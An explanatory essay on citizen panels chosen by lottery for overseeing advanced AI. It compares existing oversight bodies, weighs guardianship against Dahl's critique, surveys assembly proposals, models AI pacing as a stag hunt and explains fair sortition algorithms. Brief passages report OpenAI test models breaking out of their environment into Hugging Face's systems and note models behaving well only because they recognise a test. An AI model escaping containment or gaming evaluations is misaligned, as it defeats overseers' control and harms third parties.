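# Rotating citizen panels for the oversight of advanced AI

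## Who oversees advanced AI now, and what a rotating panel is

A rotating citizen panel is a group of ordinary people chosen by lottery to serve for a limited time, after which others replace them. Governments have used such groups to advise on planning, climate policy and constitutional change. Several writers, including the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, want something similar for advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The companies that build those models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are known as frontier developers.

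Overseeing advanced AI involves four decisions. The first is what values a model should learn in training. Some developers set these down in a document called a model constitution. The second is how much risk is acceptable, for instance how much help a model may give a would-be weapon maker before the company has to hold the model back. The third is whether to train a new model and whether to release it. The fourth comes after something goes wrong, when someone has to investigate and judge the developer's explanation. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI models under test broke out of their environment, reached the internet and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as the campaign group Eumans recounts in an opinion piece in Eunews.

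### Who decides in late 2026

The companies that build advanced AI mostly oversee it themselves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has the most elaborate arrangement for checking itself. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, fills some of the seven seats on Anthropic's board through a special share that carries votes but no financial value. In its 2023 announcement of the scheme, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company explained that ordinary directors answer to stockholders, while the harms and benefits of AI may fall on people who own no stock.

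Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms, and the sitting trustees elect the next ones. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) compares this to the way hospital directors pick their successors. The trustees consult the company when they choose, as Anthropic noted when Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank, joined. The 2023 announcement mentions no limit on re-election. Neil Buddy Shah, a global health executive, still chaired the Trust in October 2026 and was the only one of the original five left. The other trustees then were Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs (Kahn, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, 2026). The fifth seat had been empty since August, when its last holder, a former California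 Supreme Court justice, left to become an Anthropic executive.

It is harder to establish who can remove a trustee. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) complained on 7 October, in the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic's corporate structure*, that the trust agreement was still not public. Anthropic did disclose in 2023 that large enough supermajorities of stockholders can change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's latest filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

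That filing, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is the document a US company submits before it sells shares to the public. In it, Anthropic says the Trust generally elects and removes a majority of the board. But the Trust elects only three of the seven directors on its own, according to La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Stockholders elect three more, and the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes for those seats. The Trust helps nominate the seventh director, who may cast the deciding vote, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control. The trustees also have to work through directors to dismiss the chief executive, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*

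The board has its own safety and risk committee. Its two members in October were the head of the drug company Novartis and a former Trump White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Once most of the founders have left, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so only about a third of the board will change at once.

OpenAI gives the comparable job to a Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. Since the company's restructuring in October 2025, the committee has belonged to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that appoints and can remove the business's directors. Committee members are Foundation directors, and Foundation directors choose their own successors.

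A newer idea is the embedded evaluator, an outside tester with lasting, employee-like access to a developer's systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed it in an essay of 12 September 2026 and immediately committed his company to it. Such a tester may see much that a trustee never does. But the commitment is voluntary, so the company can withdraw the access. The accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September has the same weakness. The Associated Press reported it as a form of self-policing. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but no court can enforce these promises.

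Public officials have firmer powers, but over a narrower field. A Californian law in force since January 2026 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. The attorney general, whom voters elect every four years, can sue developers that don't comply. In the European Union, the European Commission's AI Office supervises the most capable models, and the Commission appoints its staff. Developers in both places still draft their own risk thresholds. The EU has postponed its main rules for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027.

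Elected legislators could go further, but they too can end up listening mainly to insiders. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) describes the nine closed "AI Insight Forums" that the US Senate's then majority leader organised from 2023. The forums gave technology executives extraordinary access to senators, and neither the press nor the public could listen. Hickok and Rotenberg partly blame this secrecy for the failure of the bills that followed, while the majority leader blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations.

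Eumans argues that no one overseeing advanced AI represents the public. This is nearly true of the decision to train or release a model, but it overstates the case for an elected attorney general.

### A test for permanent elite control

"Permanent elite control" is an easy charge to throw at any body one dislikes, so it needs a definition that people can check against a body's rules and its list of members. It has four features:

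- insiders appoint the members, whether those insiders are the company under oversight or the members already serving;
- terms are long, or members can renew them without limit;
- members come from a narrow range of backgrounds;
- the body, or the company it oversees, sets the risk thresholds that trigger action.

"Permanent" here describes the group members are drawn from, though individuals may leave quite often. Four of Anthropic's five original trustees left within about three years, and trustees chose their replacements.

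Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, is a useful contrast to the frontier developers' safety structures because its members have fixed terms. They can serve up to three three-year terms, and they include law professors, editors and a former prime minister. Meta chose the first co-chairs and then selected further members with them. The board has since taken over the search for new members, but trustees formally appoint them and can remove them for misconduct. Rose (2026), who used to work at Meta, calls the board a proof of concept for independent, expert-led bodies in *Toward Representative AI Governance*.

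The other is the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. Its 40 members serve for three years, and the General Assembly appoints them on the Secretary-General's recommendation. They assess evidence and have no say over what companies release. Before states settled those rules, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) recommended that the experts serve renewable two-year terms and have no current ties to industry or government. It also proposed a council of 40 states to approve both the experts and their main report, and a civil society advisory council that could add footnotes to the report if its members were unanimous.

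| Body | Do insiders appoint? | Long or renewable terms? | Narrow backgrounds? | Who sets risk thresholds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Trust | Yes | One year, no published limit on renewal | Several fields, all senior figures | The company |
| OpenAI's safety committee | Yes | No published limit | Mostly senior figures | The company |
| California's attorney general | No, voters do | Four years, two terms at most | Lawyers in politics | The company, in a public framework |
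| EU AI Office | No, the Commission does | Permanent and contract posts | Officials and specialists | The company, under supervision |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Largely | Three years, three terms at most | Many countries, prominent people | Meta writes the content rules |
| UN scientific panel | No, states do | Three years | Many countries, experts only | Nobody: the panel only advises |

Anthropic's Trust and OpenAI's committee come closest to the full definition. Although the Trust's trustees are insiders by appointment, they hold no equity in the company, as Anthropic (2026) stressed when Bernanke joined. This counts in the Trust's favour but is not shown in the table.

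### The case for guardians, and Dahl's reply

Anthropic's founders present themselves as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" in an early version of the filing, quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Political theorists call this idea guardianship, meaning that the people best qualified to rule should do so, and should continue to do so. The idea goes back to Plato, and there are good arguments for applying it to advanced AI.

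Advanced AI would be difficult for a rotating panel to oversee, partly because the work requires specialist knowledge. Whether a model is safe to release may depend on test results that few people can interpret, including cases in which the model behaves well only because it has recognised the test. An AI agent loose on the internet can also do its damage within hours, before a panel that meets one weekend a month hears about it. If testers find that a model can break into hospital networks, each extra person who knows the method increases the risk of a leak. Rotation also removes members who remember which assurances about earlier releases proved unreliable, leaving newcomers to take the next release on trust.

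Lasting control may also protect caution when it is unpopular. Anthropic says it hopes the Trust will focus on extreme events and ensure that managers test for catastrophic risk even when being first to market would be more profitable. It is also not clear that the public objects to experts. Rose cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than either the federal government or industry to handle AI guardrails.

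The knowledge argument applies poorly to some of today's guardians, though. The four trustees of October 2026 built their reputations in global health, national security, economics and astrophysics. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Able outsiders may well do the job after learning the subject from briefings, but advocates of citizen panels expect roughly the same of their members.

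The classic reply to guardianship comes from the American political scientist Robert Dahl, in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989). He concedes that people sensibly rely on experts all the time, as when a patient follows a doctor's advice. But the patient can still ask for a second opinion, refuse the operation or find another doctor. Guardianship is different in kind because people would hand over the final say and could not take it back.

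Dahl then divides the knowledge needed to rule into technical knowledge of what our actions will cause and moral knowledge of which outcomes are worth having and what we should give up for them. Technical expertise does not bring moral expertise, and there is no science of morality that could certify anyone as a guardian. Suppose a model would speed up drug research but would also, with some small probability, help someone make a pathogen. Specialists can try to estimate that probability, but deciding how much risk the drugs are worth is a judgement about other people's lives, and a virologist has no special standing to make it.

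His last point is that even guardians who know what is good for everyone have to keep wanting it when nobody can dismiss them. Those who hold power tend to neglect the interests of people who have no share in it.

Rose proposes that the public define values and priorities and that experts put them into practice, which fits Dahl's distinction. This division is sensible, but it is hard to maintain in real cases because whoever draws up the options has already made part of the choice.

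Dahl's reply does not address some arguments for guardians, such as that they could act faster than a panel and keep secrets more safely. It is also an argument for democracy in general, so a reader could accept all of it and still conclude that elected legislatures, rather than citizen panels, should regulate AI. But late in the book, Dahl worries that specialists are gaining control of complex policy even in democracies. He suggests a "minipopulus" of about a thousand randomly selected citizens who would study an issue for perhaps a year and advise alongside the legislature.

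### Lotteries, assemblies and rotation

Dahl's minipopulus uses sortition, which means choosing people for a public role by lottery instead of election or appointment. Ancient Athens filled its Council of Five Hundred this way. Councillors served for a year, and no citizen could serve more than twice. Jury service is the version most people know today.

A citizens' assembly applies the method to policy. Organisers typically invite thousands of randomly selected households. They then hold a second lottery among those who accept, with quotas so that the members match the population in traits such as age, sex, region and education. This stratified lottery matters because people who volunteer tend to differ from those who don't. Members hear from witnesses, question them, discuss the issue in small groups and vote on recommendations. A permanent staff, the secretariat, usually arranges the papers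 and speakers.

Most assemblies deal with one question and then dissolve. A standing panel continues indefinitely while its members change, and their terms can be staggered. If a panel of 60 replaces 20 people every four months, each member serves for a year, and 40 of the 60 always have at least four months' experience. This partly addresses the worry about continuity. Rotation is also needed to remove people from power, as elections do elsewhere, because voters cannot remove someone chosen by lottery. Dahl's own standard is that people must be able to take power back, so a lottery panel whose members served without time limits would be a guardianship too. Regular replacement may also make capture harder, in which an overseer comes to favour the interests of those it oversees or those who run it.

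"Rotating", "diverse" and "citizen-based" are separate properties, though proposals often use the terms together as if they meant one thing. A body can have any of the three without the others. A panel is rotating if its members have to leave after a set time. It is diverse if they differ in ways that bear on the decision, such as income, country, disability or occupation. It is citizen-based if any adult in the population can get a seat without a credential or nomination. The UN's scientific panel has fixed terms and members from every region, but it is not citizen-based. A jury is citizen-based and changes with every trial, but its twelve randomly chosen members may be much alike. If a developer appointed a new set of distinguished professors every year, the panel would be rotating, but the developer would still control every appointment.

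## Designs proposed for AI

"A citizens' assembly on AI" could mean a thousand people who meet for a fortnight, or a hundred who serve for two years. The designs are easiest to compare by who convenes the panel, how many members it has, how they are selected, how long they serve, what their task is and what force their decision has.

### Assemblies for the whole world

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the psychologist Gary Marcus both asked the US Congress for an AI regulator modelled on the Food and Drug Administration. In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) objected that neither man had mentioned the public. They proposed a global assembly that would agree on the limits of AI and write a universal bill of rights to guide its development. Local assemblies would then turn these principles into policies that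 suit their own laws and politics. People without a seat could take part through online consultations.

Under this proposal, the United Nations would commission the process because it is the most likely source of global legitimacy. Others, including leaders in AI and participatory democracy, would design and run it. The governing body would also include former members of citizens' assemblies, balanced between richer and poorer countries. Including them is a good idea because people who have sat on a panel know how a secretariat can steer one. But if the "leaders in AI" include company executives, frontier developers would help design the body meant to limit them.

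The three authors do not say how many members the assembly would have, how long they would serve or whether anyone would have to obey it. Landemore partly answered one of these questions in early 2024, when she urged the World Economic Forum to back a permanent global assembly. Its supporters hoped to launch it at a UN summit that September. The following March, Patel and Wilson (2025) reported in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that organisers were still setting up such an assembly, which would deal with climate first.

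Connected by Data, a British group that campaigns for public involvement in decisions about data, took a more flexible approach. After interviews and workshops in mid-2024, Davies (2024), in *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence*, set out options that a sponsor could choose from:

- citizens review the results of AI summits and scientific reports;
- an independent global assembly deals with AI alone;
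- many local dialogues around the world discuss AI and pool their results;
- a large online process uses technology to collect and combine people's views;
- assemblies that already have another subject add AI to their agenda.

These options involve different trade-offs. Citizens who review a summit have an audience of officials, but the organizers have already set the agenda. An independent assembly can choose its own questions, though no government has promised to consider its conclusions. Adding AI to an existing assembly's agenda is probably the cheapest option, but it leaves members the least time to learn about the subject.

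Before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, and the research centre GovLab argued for starting public deliberation at local and regional level rather than world level. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a different worry through a hypothetical world climate assembly in the early 1970s that called air pollution important and climate change a problem for later. Governments might have cited that verdict for decades. A standing panel could at least revise its verdict as new members and evidence arrived.

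The same author expects that AI safety would not come up in most assemblies outside a few countries. An organiser could put it on the agenda, but then the organiser, not the members, would decide what matters.

### Landemore's three tiers

By August 2026 Landemore thought there might be no time to build a global assembly first. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, she still prefers in-person meetings in as many countries as possible, but proposes starting with the fastest method available and improving on it later.

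In the first tier, AI companies would use their own chatbots to ask people what they want AI to do, what it should never be allowed to do and who should govern it. ChatGPT alone had 900 million weekly users in February 2026. The companies' models would combine the answers into a draft constitution for AI within months. The results could also be broken down by region, so that a worldwide average would not hide disagreements such as the one between Western concern for individual privacy and the interest in data sovereignty in Africa and India. Participants at this stage would be people who already use the chatbots, with no selection by lottery.

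In the second tier, participants would discuss the first draft online, with AI systems moderating, and replace the parts they rejected. The third tier would take years. Countries and regions would hold citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible, and pass the results to a final global assembly, which Landemore thinks the UN should convene. That assembly could ratify, amend or reject the earlier text.

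Landemore acknowledges weaknesses in the first tier. Chatbot users are not a fair sample of humanity, and nobody can easily check how a model turns millions of answers into one text. She also cites an Economist investigation that compared 25 leading models with a values survey covering 88 countries. The models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's, and some models were more secular or individualist than any society in the survey. Using several models would leave a record of where they disagreed, but a few companies would still control them all.

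She answers that later tiers can correct the first, much as democracies that began by excluding women later included them. But that correction took generations, and she proposed her plan because there may be only a few years. If time runs out, the world will be left with the first tier, which depends most on the companies because they would have run the consultation and supplied the models that summarised it. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, discussed this problem of platform power with her in October on *Scaling Laws* (2026), a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare.

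The finished constitution would have about the same force as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court could enforce it, but campaigners could cite it, and governments that ignored it would damage their reputations. Landemore adds that countries that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research and to favourable deals on chips and computing power. This threat is weaker against the countries that matter most, such as the United States, which has the leading designer of AI chips and so has little reason to fear exclusion from a chip deal.

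### A regulator with citizen lawmakers

The most detailed global design, and one of the oldest, is an unsigned 2023 charter for an Artificial Intelligence Regulation Authority (AIRA). The charter draws heavily on Landemore's lectures at Yale. Her own plans would produce only principles, whereas AIRA would pass rules and punish companies that broke them.

AIRA would be a non-profit with an assembly of 1,170 people, six from each of 195 countries. Organisers would pick six random points in each country, weighted by population density, and recruit one person near each. Members would meet in person seven hours a day for two weeks and receive a salary in line with UN pay. They would spend roughly the first week learning and the second deliberating. A rule would need the votes of two-thirds of the members. Each assembly would have 1,170 new members.

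A separate committee of 25 specialists would enforce the rules. The assembly would have to confirm each member by a two-thirds vote. The committee could check companies' reports and issue fines, but not propose rules. If a company kept breaking the rules, the dispute would go to international arbitration, a private process in which each side names one arbitrator and those two choose a third. The drafters favor arbitration because 172 countries have agreed to enforce arbitrators' decisions, so AIRA would not need 195 parliaments to adopt its rules.

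The weak point is that arbitration binds only those who agree to it, so a frontier developer would first have to accept AIRA's authority. The drafters give several reasons why it might. Customers may prefer companies they trust, and once one company joined, those outside would look worse. A company could also escape blame for hard ethical choices by pointing to rules somebody else had made. These reasons might persuade a developer to accept mild rules, but they seem much too weak to make it accept a rule that delays a profitable model.

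The statistical argument for AIRA's 1,170 seats is also mistaken. The drafters note that about 1,067 people are enough to represent the world's population with a 3% margin of error, but that applies to a simple random sample of everyone on Earth. AIRA gives each country six seats, so China and India, with about a third of the world's people, would together get 12 seats, or 1%. The drafters chose equal seats to stop the largest countries from dominating, which is reasonable, but it means the members would not mirror humanity.

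Replacing all the members every two weeks would also disrupt continuity. To preserve some of it, the proposal would keep the experts on from one assembly to the next. Companies would nominate some of these experts, as would universities and research institutes. The experts would have no vote, but they would be the only participants who had attended the previous assembly.

In *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, Antoine Vergne proposes separate citizen juries that work in parallel on safety, the economy, rights and issues that affect the whole planet. A "meta-jury" would settle conflicts between them, and a public record would include every hearing, vote and expert briefing. Dividing the work by subject could spare members from learning everything at once, but many decisions would fall under several subjects. For example, a model that designs drugs but might also help to make weapons would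 concern at least the safety and economy juries.

Vergne thinks juries can keep up with AI because they can reconvene quickly, though his own example, the French climate convention, needed seven long weekends. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* says deliberation may slow decisions just enough to make them safer and more legitimate.

### Frazier's constitution council

Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a panel for one country and one task. He objects that no democratic body has overseen the writing of model constitutions. His People's AI Constitution Council would work as follows:

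1. A lottery selects a representative group of 100 people from across the United States, who serve for two years.
2. Before their term begins, members spend three months on a briefing. They learn the basics of AI and then the latest thinking on model constitutions. Experts from government and industry prepare the material, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models, probably compiles and vets it.
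3. Frontier developers, universities and research groups submit constitutions. Members of the public can submit one too if they collect 100,000 electronic signatures. CAISI checks that no submission lacks an essential part or poses undue risks.
4. The Council chooses three of the submissions. It does not write its own.
5. The federal government makes adopting one of the three a condition for selling it AI models. Developers remain free to refuse and lose the contracts.
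6. The three constitutions stay in force for two years. CAISI tests how models trained on them behave, and it can call the Council back and suggest amendments if AI outgrows them. The next Council may keep, change or replace them.

The use of federal contracts is the best part of this design. The government already sets conditions on what it buys, so the design doesn't require a new world regulator or depend on developers volunteering. Frazier expects that few developers will give up federal contracts and that large firms and non-profits will start to prefer models that meet the same standard.

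Choosing between finished texts is easier for 100 newcomers than drafting one, but it gives a lot of power to those who draft and screen the texts. Suppose three large developers each submit the constitution they already use, and the Council selects all three because they are the most polished. All three companies would then qualify for contracts without revising their constitutions. The members may have judged well, and the public would have had a say, but the models would not change.

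The screening also needs care because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which answers to the president. An administration that disliked a submission could press the agency to find "undue risks" in it. CAISI would probably also vet the briefing, so one agency could influence both what the members know and what they may choose.

The Council would provide only part of the oversight of advanced AI, because it would have no vote on whether a company trains or releases a more dangerous model. Frazier also leaves developers free to sell models trained to other standards, so a company could build one version for federal agencies and another for everyone else.

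### The designs side by side

A dash marks a question that the proposal leaves open.

| Proposal | Convener | Members | Selection | Term | Task | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landemore and colleagues, 2023 | UN | — | Lottery | — | Limits of AI, bill of rights | — |
| Davies's options, 2024 | Varies | Varies | Varies | Varies | From reviewing summits to a separate global assembly | Varies |
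| Landemore's three tiers, 2026 | AI companies first, UN last | Potentially hundreds of millions in tier one, then — | Chatbot users in tier one, assemblies in tier three | — | Global constitution for AI | Moral and diplomatic pressure |
| AIRA, 2023 | The non-profit itself | 1,170 | Lottery, six per country | Two weeks | Rules for AI companies | Fines and arbitration for companies that join |
| Vergne's juries | — | — | Lottery | — | Safety, economy, rights, global matters | — |
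| Frazier's Council, 2026 | — | 100 | Lottery, representative group | Two years | Choose three model constitutions | Condition for federal contracts |

Only AIRA and Frazier's Council have a stated term, so most of the plans lack rotation. As the table shows, the plans vary just as much in how binding their decisions would be. *Democratic AI is Possible. The Democracy Levels* (2024) offers a framework for this comparison, based on how far a company or government hands a decision over to a democratic process. By that standard, Frazier's 100 Americans would have more power than Landemore's hundreds of millions of chatbot users, because no one would have to follow the users' draft.

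### Pacing AI as a stag hunt

A panel might also help rivals trust each other. In his September essay on embedded evaluators, Amodei also called for slower progress at the frontier, and Altman and Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, agreed within hours. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have asked Washington to back an international slowdown. Yet the race continues. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, attribute this to two races, one inside the other. Companies compete with each other, and so do the American and Chinese governments. American companies and officials use the race with China as their main argument against binding rules at home.

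People often describe such a race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Landemore and Tang think it is closer to a stag hunt. In Rousseau's story, hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, but each could leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. Everyone prefers the stag, and a hunter goes after the hare only when he stops trusting the others.

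A table shows the difference. Two developers, A and B, each choose to pace themselves or race. The numbers are invented and show how good each result is for each developer, with A's first.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If A is sure what B will do, A should do the same, because pacing earns A 4 rather than 3 if B paces, and racing earns A 2 rather than 0 if B races. Mutual pacing and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and which one occurs depends on trust. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B pacing. On average, pacing is worth 4*p* to A, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Pacing is therefore better only when *p* is above two-thirds.

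More developers make this harder. If there are six and a single defector would spoil the slowdown, each company has to believe that all five others will keep to it. To be two-thirds confident of that, it would need just over 92% confidence in each rival, assuming their decisions are independent.

If a developer that races alone gets 5 instead of 3, racing is worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than the 4*p* from slowing down, however much A trusts B. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance cannot solve it. The argument therefore depends on whether racing ahead alone is worth more than slowing down together.

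Landemore and Tang say racing alone is worth less, because a lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. How much less depends on how likely a company thinks disaster is. Suppose racing alone is worth 5 if all goes well and −10 if it ends in catastrophe, with the other numbers unchanged. Racing alone is then worse than a shared slowdown only if the chance of catastrophe is above about 7%. An executive who puts the risk at 10% is in a stag hunt, while a rival who puts it at 3% is in a prisoner's dilemma. They can therefore disagree about whether to stop even if they agree about how the other will behave.

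The executives' statements are weak evidence of which game they are in. In the first table, A gains if B paces, even when A intends to race, so a company that plans to race also has a reason to praise restraint. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point about stag hunts in 1990. The pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI to admit embedded evaluators are stronger evidence, because opening up to outsiders would hurt a company with something to hide.

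Governments may be in a different game from companies. Landemore and Tang note that Washington and Beijing each fear giving the other a strategic advantage. Fear of falling behind fits a stag hunt, and better information could reduce it. But a government that wants to dominate may prefer leading alone to a mutual slowdown, even if it fully trusts the other side to comply, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation is still possible in that game if the two sides interact repeatedly and can punish cheating. But with advanced AI, one side might worry that the other could get permanently ahead by cheating successfully just once.

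### Could an assembly be the witness?

Landemore and Tang think a stag hunt requires verification and a witness that all sides find credible. Verification helps even before trust grows. Suppose evaluators usually catch a cheat early, so that a developer racing alone gets 2.5 instead of 3 and the developer it cheated gets 1.5 instead of 0. Pacing is then the better choice for A if it thinks the chance that B will also pace is above 25%, rather than above 67%.

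A rival still has to believe what the evaluators report, and Landemore and Tang doubt that it would, because the companies hire the evaluators and set the risk thresholds themselves. They instead propose a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and governments.

Members of such an assembly would own no special stake in OpenAI and would not be hoping for a job there, and bribing several hundred strangers is harder than bribing one official. But the members would have to rely on technical specialists to tell them whether a company had secretly started a large training run. If Chinese officials suspected an American evaluator of covering for OpenAI, citizens who had listened to the same evaluator would hardly reassure them.

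Independence from governments is also hardest to secure in the countries where it matters most, such as China. Chinese members would go home to live under their government, which could put pressure on them or stop them from attending. AIRA's drafters faced this difficulty in 2023, when they counted only 24 full democracies and thought it very unlikely that every country would allow its own national assembly. They even considered that AIRA might have to follow Beijing's position on Taiwan to have any influence over Chinese companies.

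Arms control offers another way to build trust. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union sent inspectors to each other's sites, so each could rely on its own people instead of a neutral witness. AI companies would resist such inspections more strongly, since a rival's inspectors might learn how to copy their models. A jointly appointed technical body might avoid this problem, but its members would need expertise more than they would need to resemble the world's population.

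An assembly seems better suited to deciding what the inspectors should look for. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that assemblies could set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and judge afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. If this approach were applied to a slowdown, the assembly could set the risk thresholds. Inspectors would establish whether a company had crossed one, and the assembly would judge the company's explanation in public.

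Patel and Wilson hope instead that a global assembly would educate and activate millions of people. This could make racing politically damaging. In the prisoner's dilemma above, any penalty greater than 1 for racing alone would turn the game into a stag hunt. But public anger does not put equal pressure on every government. If it restrained the United States but not China, only the United States would slow down, which is the outcome opponents of a slowdown warn about.

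## Choosing members by lottery

Most people randomly invited to join a citizens' assembly decline, so the stratified lottery that follows can only draw from volunteers. According to Claudia Chwalisz, who has studied assemblies and similar panels for the OECD, 59% of them used this two-stage method, making it the most common.

### Who says yes

Few people accept an invitation to join a citizen panel. The blog post *Explaining non-participation in deliberative mini-publics* (2017), about Vincent Jacquet's article of the same name, lists acceptance rates of 1% for America Speaks in the United States, 3% in Belgium, 5.7% in Ontario and 6.2% in the Netherlands. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) puts the typical rate at 2% to 5%, so 10,000 invitations produce a pool of 200 to 500 people.

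Good pay probably helps recruitment. The Good Council, a private assembly of 50 people in Austria, met over six weekends in 2024 to discuss inequality and give away €25 million of an heiress's money. It paid members €1,200 a weekend, well above the usual rate, and provided childcare and interpreters. Disslbacher, Haselmayer and colleagues (2025) report in *The Good Council* that about 1,400 of the 10,000 people invited registered. But the chance to hand out €25 million may also have attracted people, and few panels can offer that.

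*Nonparticipation in democratic assemblies* reports that people who don't take part tend to have lower social status, less spare time and less interest in politics. Jacquet notes that educated and politically active people are over-represented among those who accept, but only to a limited degree. In *Overcoming hurdles to participation*, the German consultancy ifok estimates that about 70% of refusals come from lack of time, lack of interest or poor health, which organisers can only partly address. It attributes only 3% to 7% to problems organisers can solve, such as language barriers or a fear of not knowing enough.

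Rewording the invitation letter can still raise acceptance somewhat. In *Representative Personalities?*, Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues (2024) invited 14,999 Austrians to one-day assemblies on the lessons of the pandemic, randomly assigning each person one of three letters. The standard letter asked for ideas and solutions, and another asked for personal experiences. The third stressed that people's views differ and that those who had rarely been heard should have a voice. It raised the acceptance rate by about 17% relative to the standard letter.

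But education affected acceptance far more than the letter's wording did. The odds of accepting were more than twice as high for people with the Austrian school-leaving certificate as for people without it. The paper reports that the third letter worked mainly on better-educated people, but its analysis seems not to separate the letter's effect from educated people's greater willingness in general.

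A pool of volunteers is therefore lopsided however politely the organisers ask. Lisbon's citizens' assembly chose its members without stratifying, and they more often had white-collar jobs and more formal education, according to *Who Participates in Deliberative Democracy (and Does it Matter)?*

### What quotas cost

Quotas make a panel more like the population, but they give volunteers unequal chances of selection. Suppose 1,000 people volunteer for 100 seats, and 600 of them are graduates, although graduates make up only 35% of the population. A plain lottery would give every volunteer a 10% chance and seat about 60 graduates. If the organisers instead reserve 35 seats for graduates, each graduate has a 35 in 600 chance (5.8%) and each non-graduate has a 65 in 400 chance (16.3%).

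The chances of selection look less unequal if we count everyone who was invited, not only those who volunteered. Suppose the organisers invited 7,000 graduates and 13,000 non-graduates. Before anyone replied, a graduate's average chance of a seat was 35 in 7,000 and a non-graduate's was 65 in 13,000, which are both 0.5%. Non-graduates as a group are less willing to serve, and the quota makes up for this by favouring the few who are willing, although those few may think quite differently from the ones who refused.

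Real lotteries have quotas for several traits at once, usually with a little slack. For example, a panel of 40 might need 19 to 21 women. Finding even one group that meets all the quotas is hard for a computer. Older software added one person at a time, choosing at random among those who seemed unlikely to break a quota later. This usually produced a valid panel, but it didn't control each volunteer's chance of being chosen.

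Volunteers' chances of being selected can be very unequal. Flanigan and colleagues examined ten real pools using LEGACY, the selection method then used by the Sortition Foundation, a British organiser of assemblies. In nine of them, LEGACY almost never picked some of the volunteers. One assembly had 1,727 volunteers for 110 seats, so an equal chance would have been 6.4%, but the unluckiest person's chance was at most 0.03%. The people LEGACY passed over had many traits that were too common in the pool. An example might be a retired graduate in a pool with too many graduates and retired people.

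Such people's chances of being chosen were typically less than a hundredth of the average, too low for a higher rate of volunteering to make up the difference. When 2% to 5% of people accept an invitation, even a group in which everyone accepted would volunteer only 20 to 50 times as often as average.

### Raising the lowest chance

Flanigan and colleagues developed an alternative called LEXIMIN. It looks for the lottery that gives the volunteer least likely to be chosen the highest possible chance. If several lotteries tie, it picks the one where the second-lowest chance is highest, then the third-lowest, and so on.

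A tiny example shows the idea. Two seats must go to one woman and one man, and also to one graduate and one non-graduate. Six people volunteer:

- Ana and Beth, who are female graduates;
- Carl and Dan, who are male non-graduates;
- Eva, a female non-graduate;
- Finn, a male graduate.

Only five pairs meet the quotas. Ana or Beth can serve with Carl or Dan, and Eva can serve with Finn. If all five pairs were equally likely, Eva and Finn would each have a 20% chance of being chosen and the others 40%. LEXIMIN instead gives all six people a one-in-three chance by choosing Eva and Finn's pair more often.

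A real pool allows far too many panels to list, so LEXIMIN starts with a few valid panels and finds the fairest lottery among them. It then searches for the panel that would most improve this lottery, adds it and recalculates, repeating this until no other panel would help. LEXIMIN took 67 minutes on an ordinary laptop for the largest of the ten pools.

In the assembly with 1,727 volunteers, LEXIMIN raised the lowest chance of selection from at most 0.03% under LEGACY to 2.6%. Across the ten pools, the volunteers least likely to be chosen under LEXIMIN had between 26% and 65% of the chance they would have if everyone's were equal. In the typical pool, LEGACY gave nearly half the volunteers a lower chance than LEXIMIN gave anyone.

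LEXIMIN also made it possible to hold the draw in public. For an assembly in Michigan, the organisers turned its result into a list of 1,000 panels, numbered 000 to 999, and picked one by drawing its three digits with lottery machines. Volunteers could look up how many of the 1,000 panels included them. A panel that can delay a profitable AI model will face accusations of rigging, so a public draw would be worth having even if it made volunteers' chances of selection slightly less equal.

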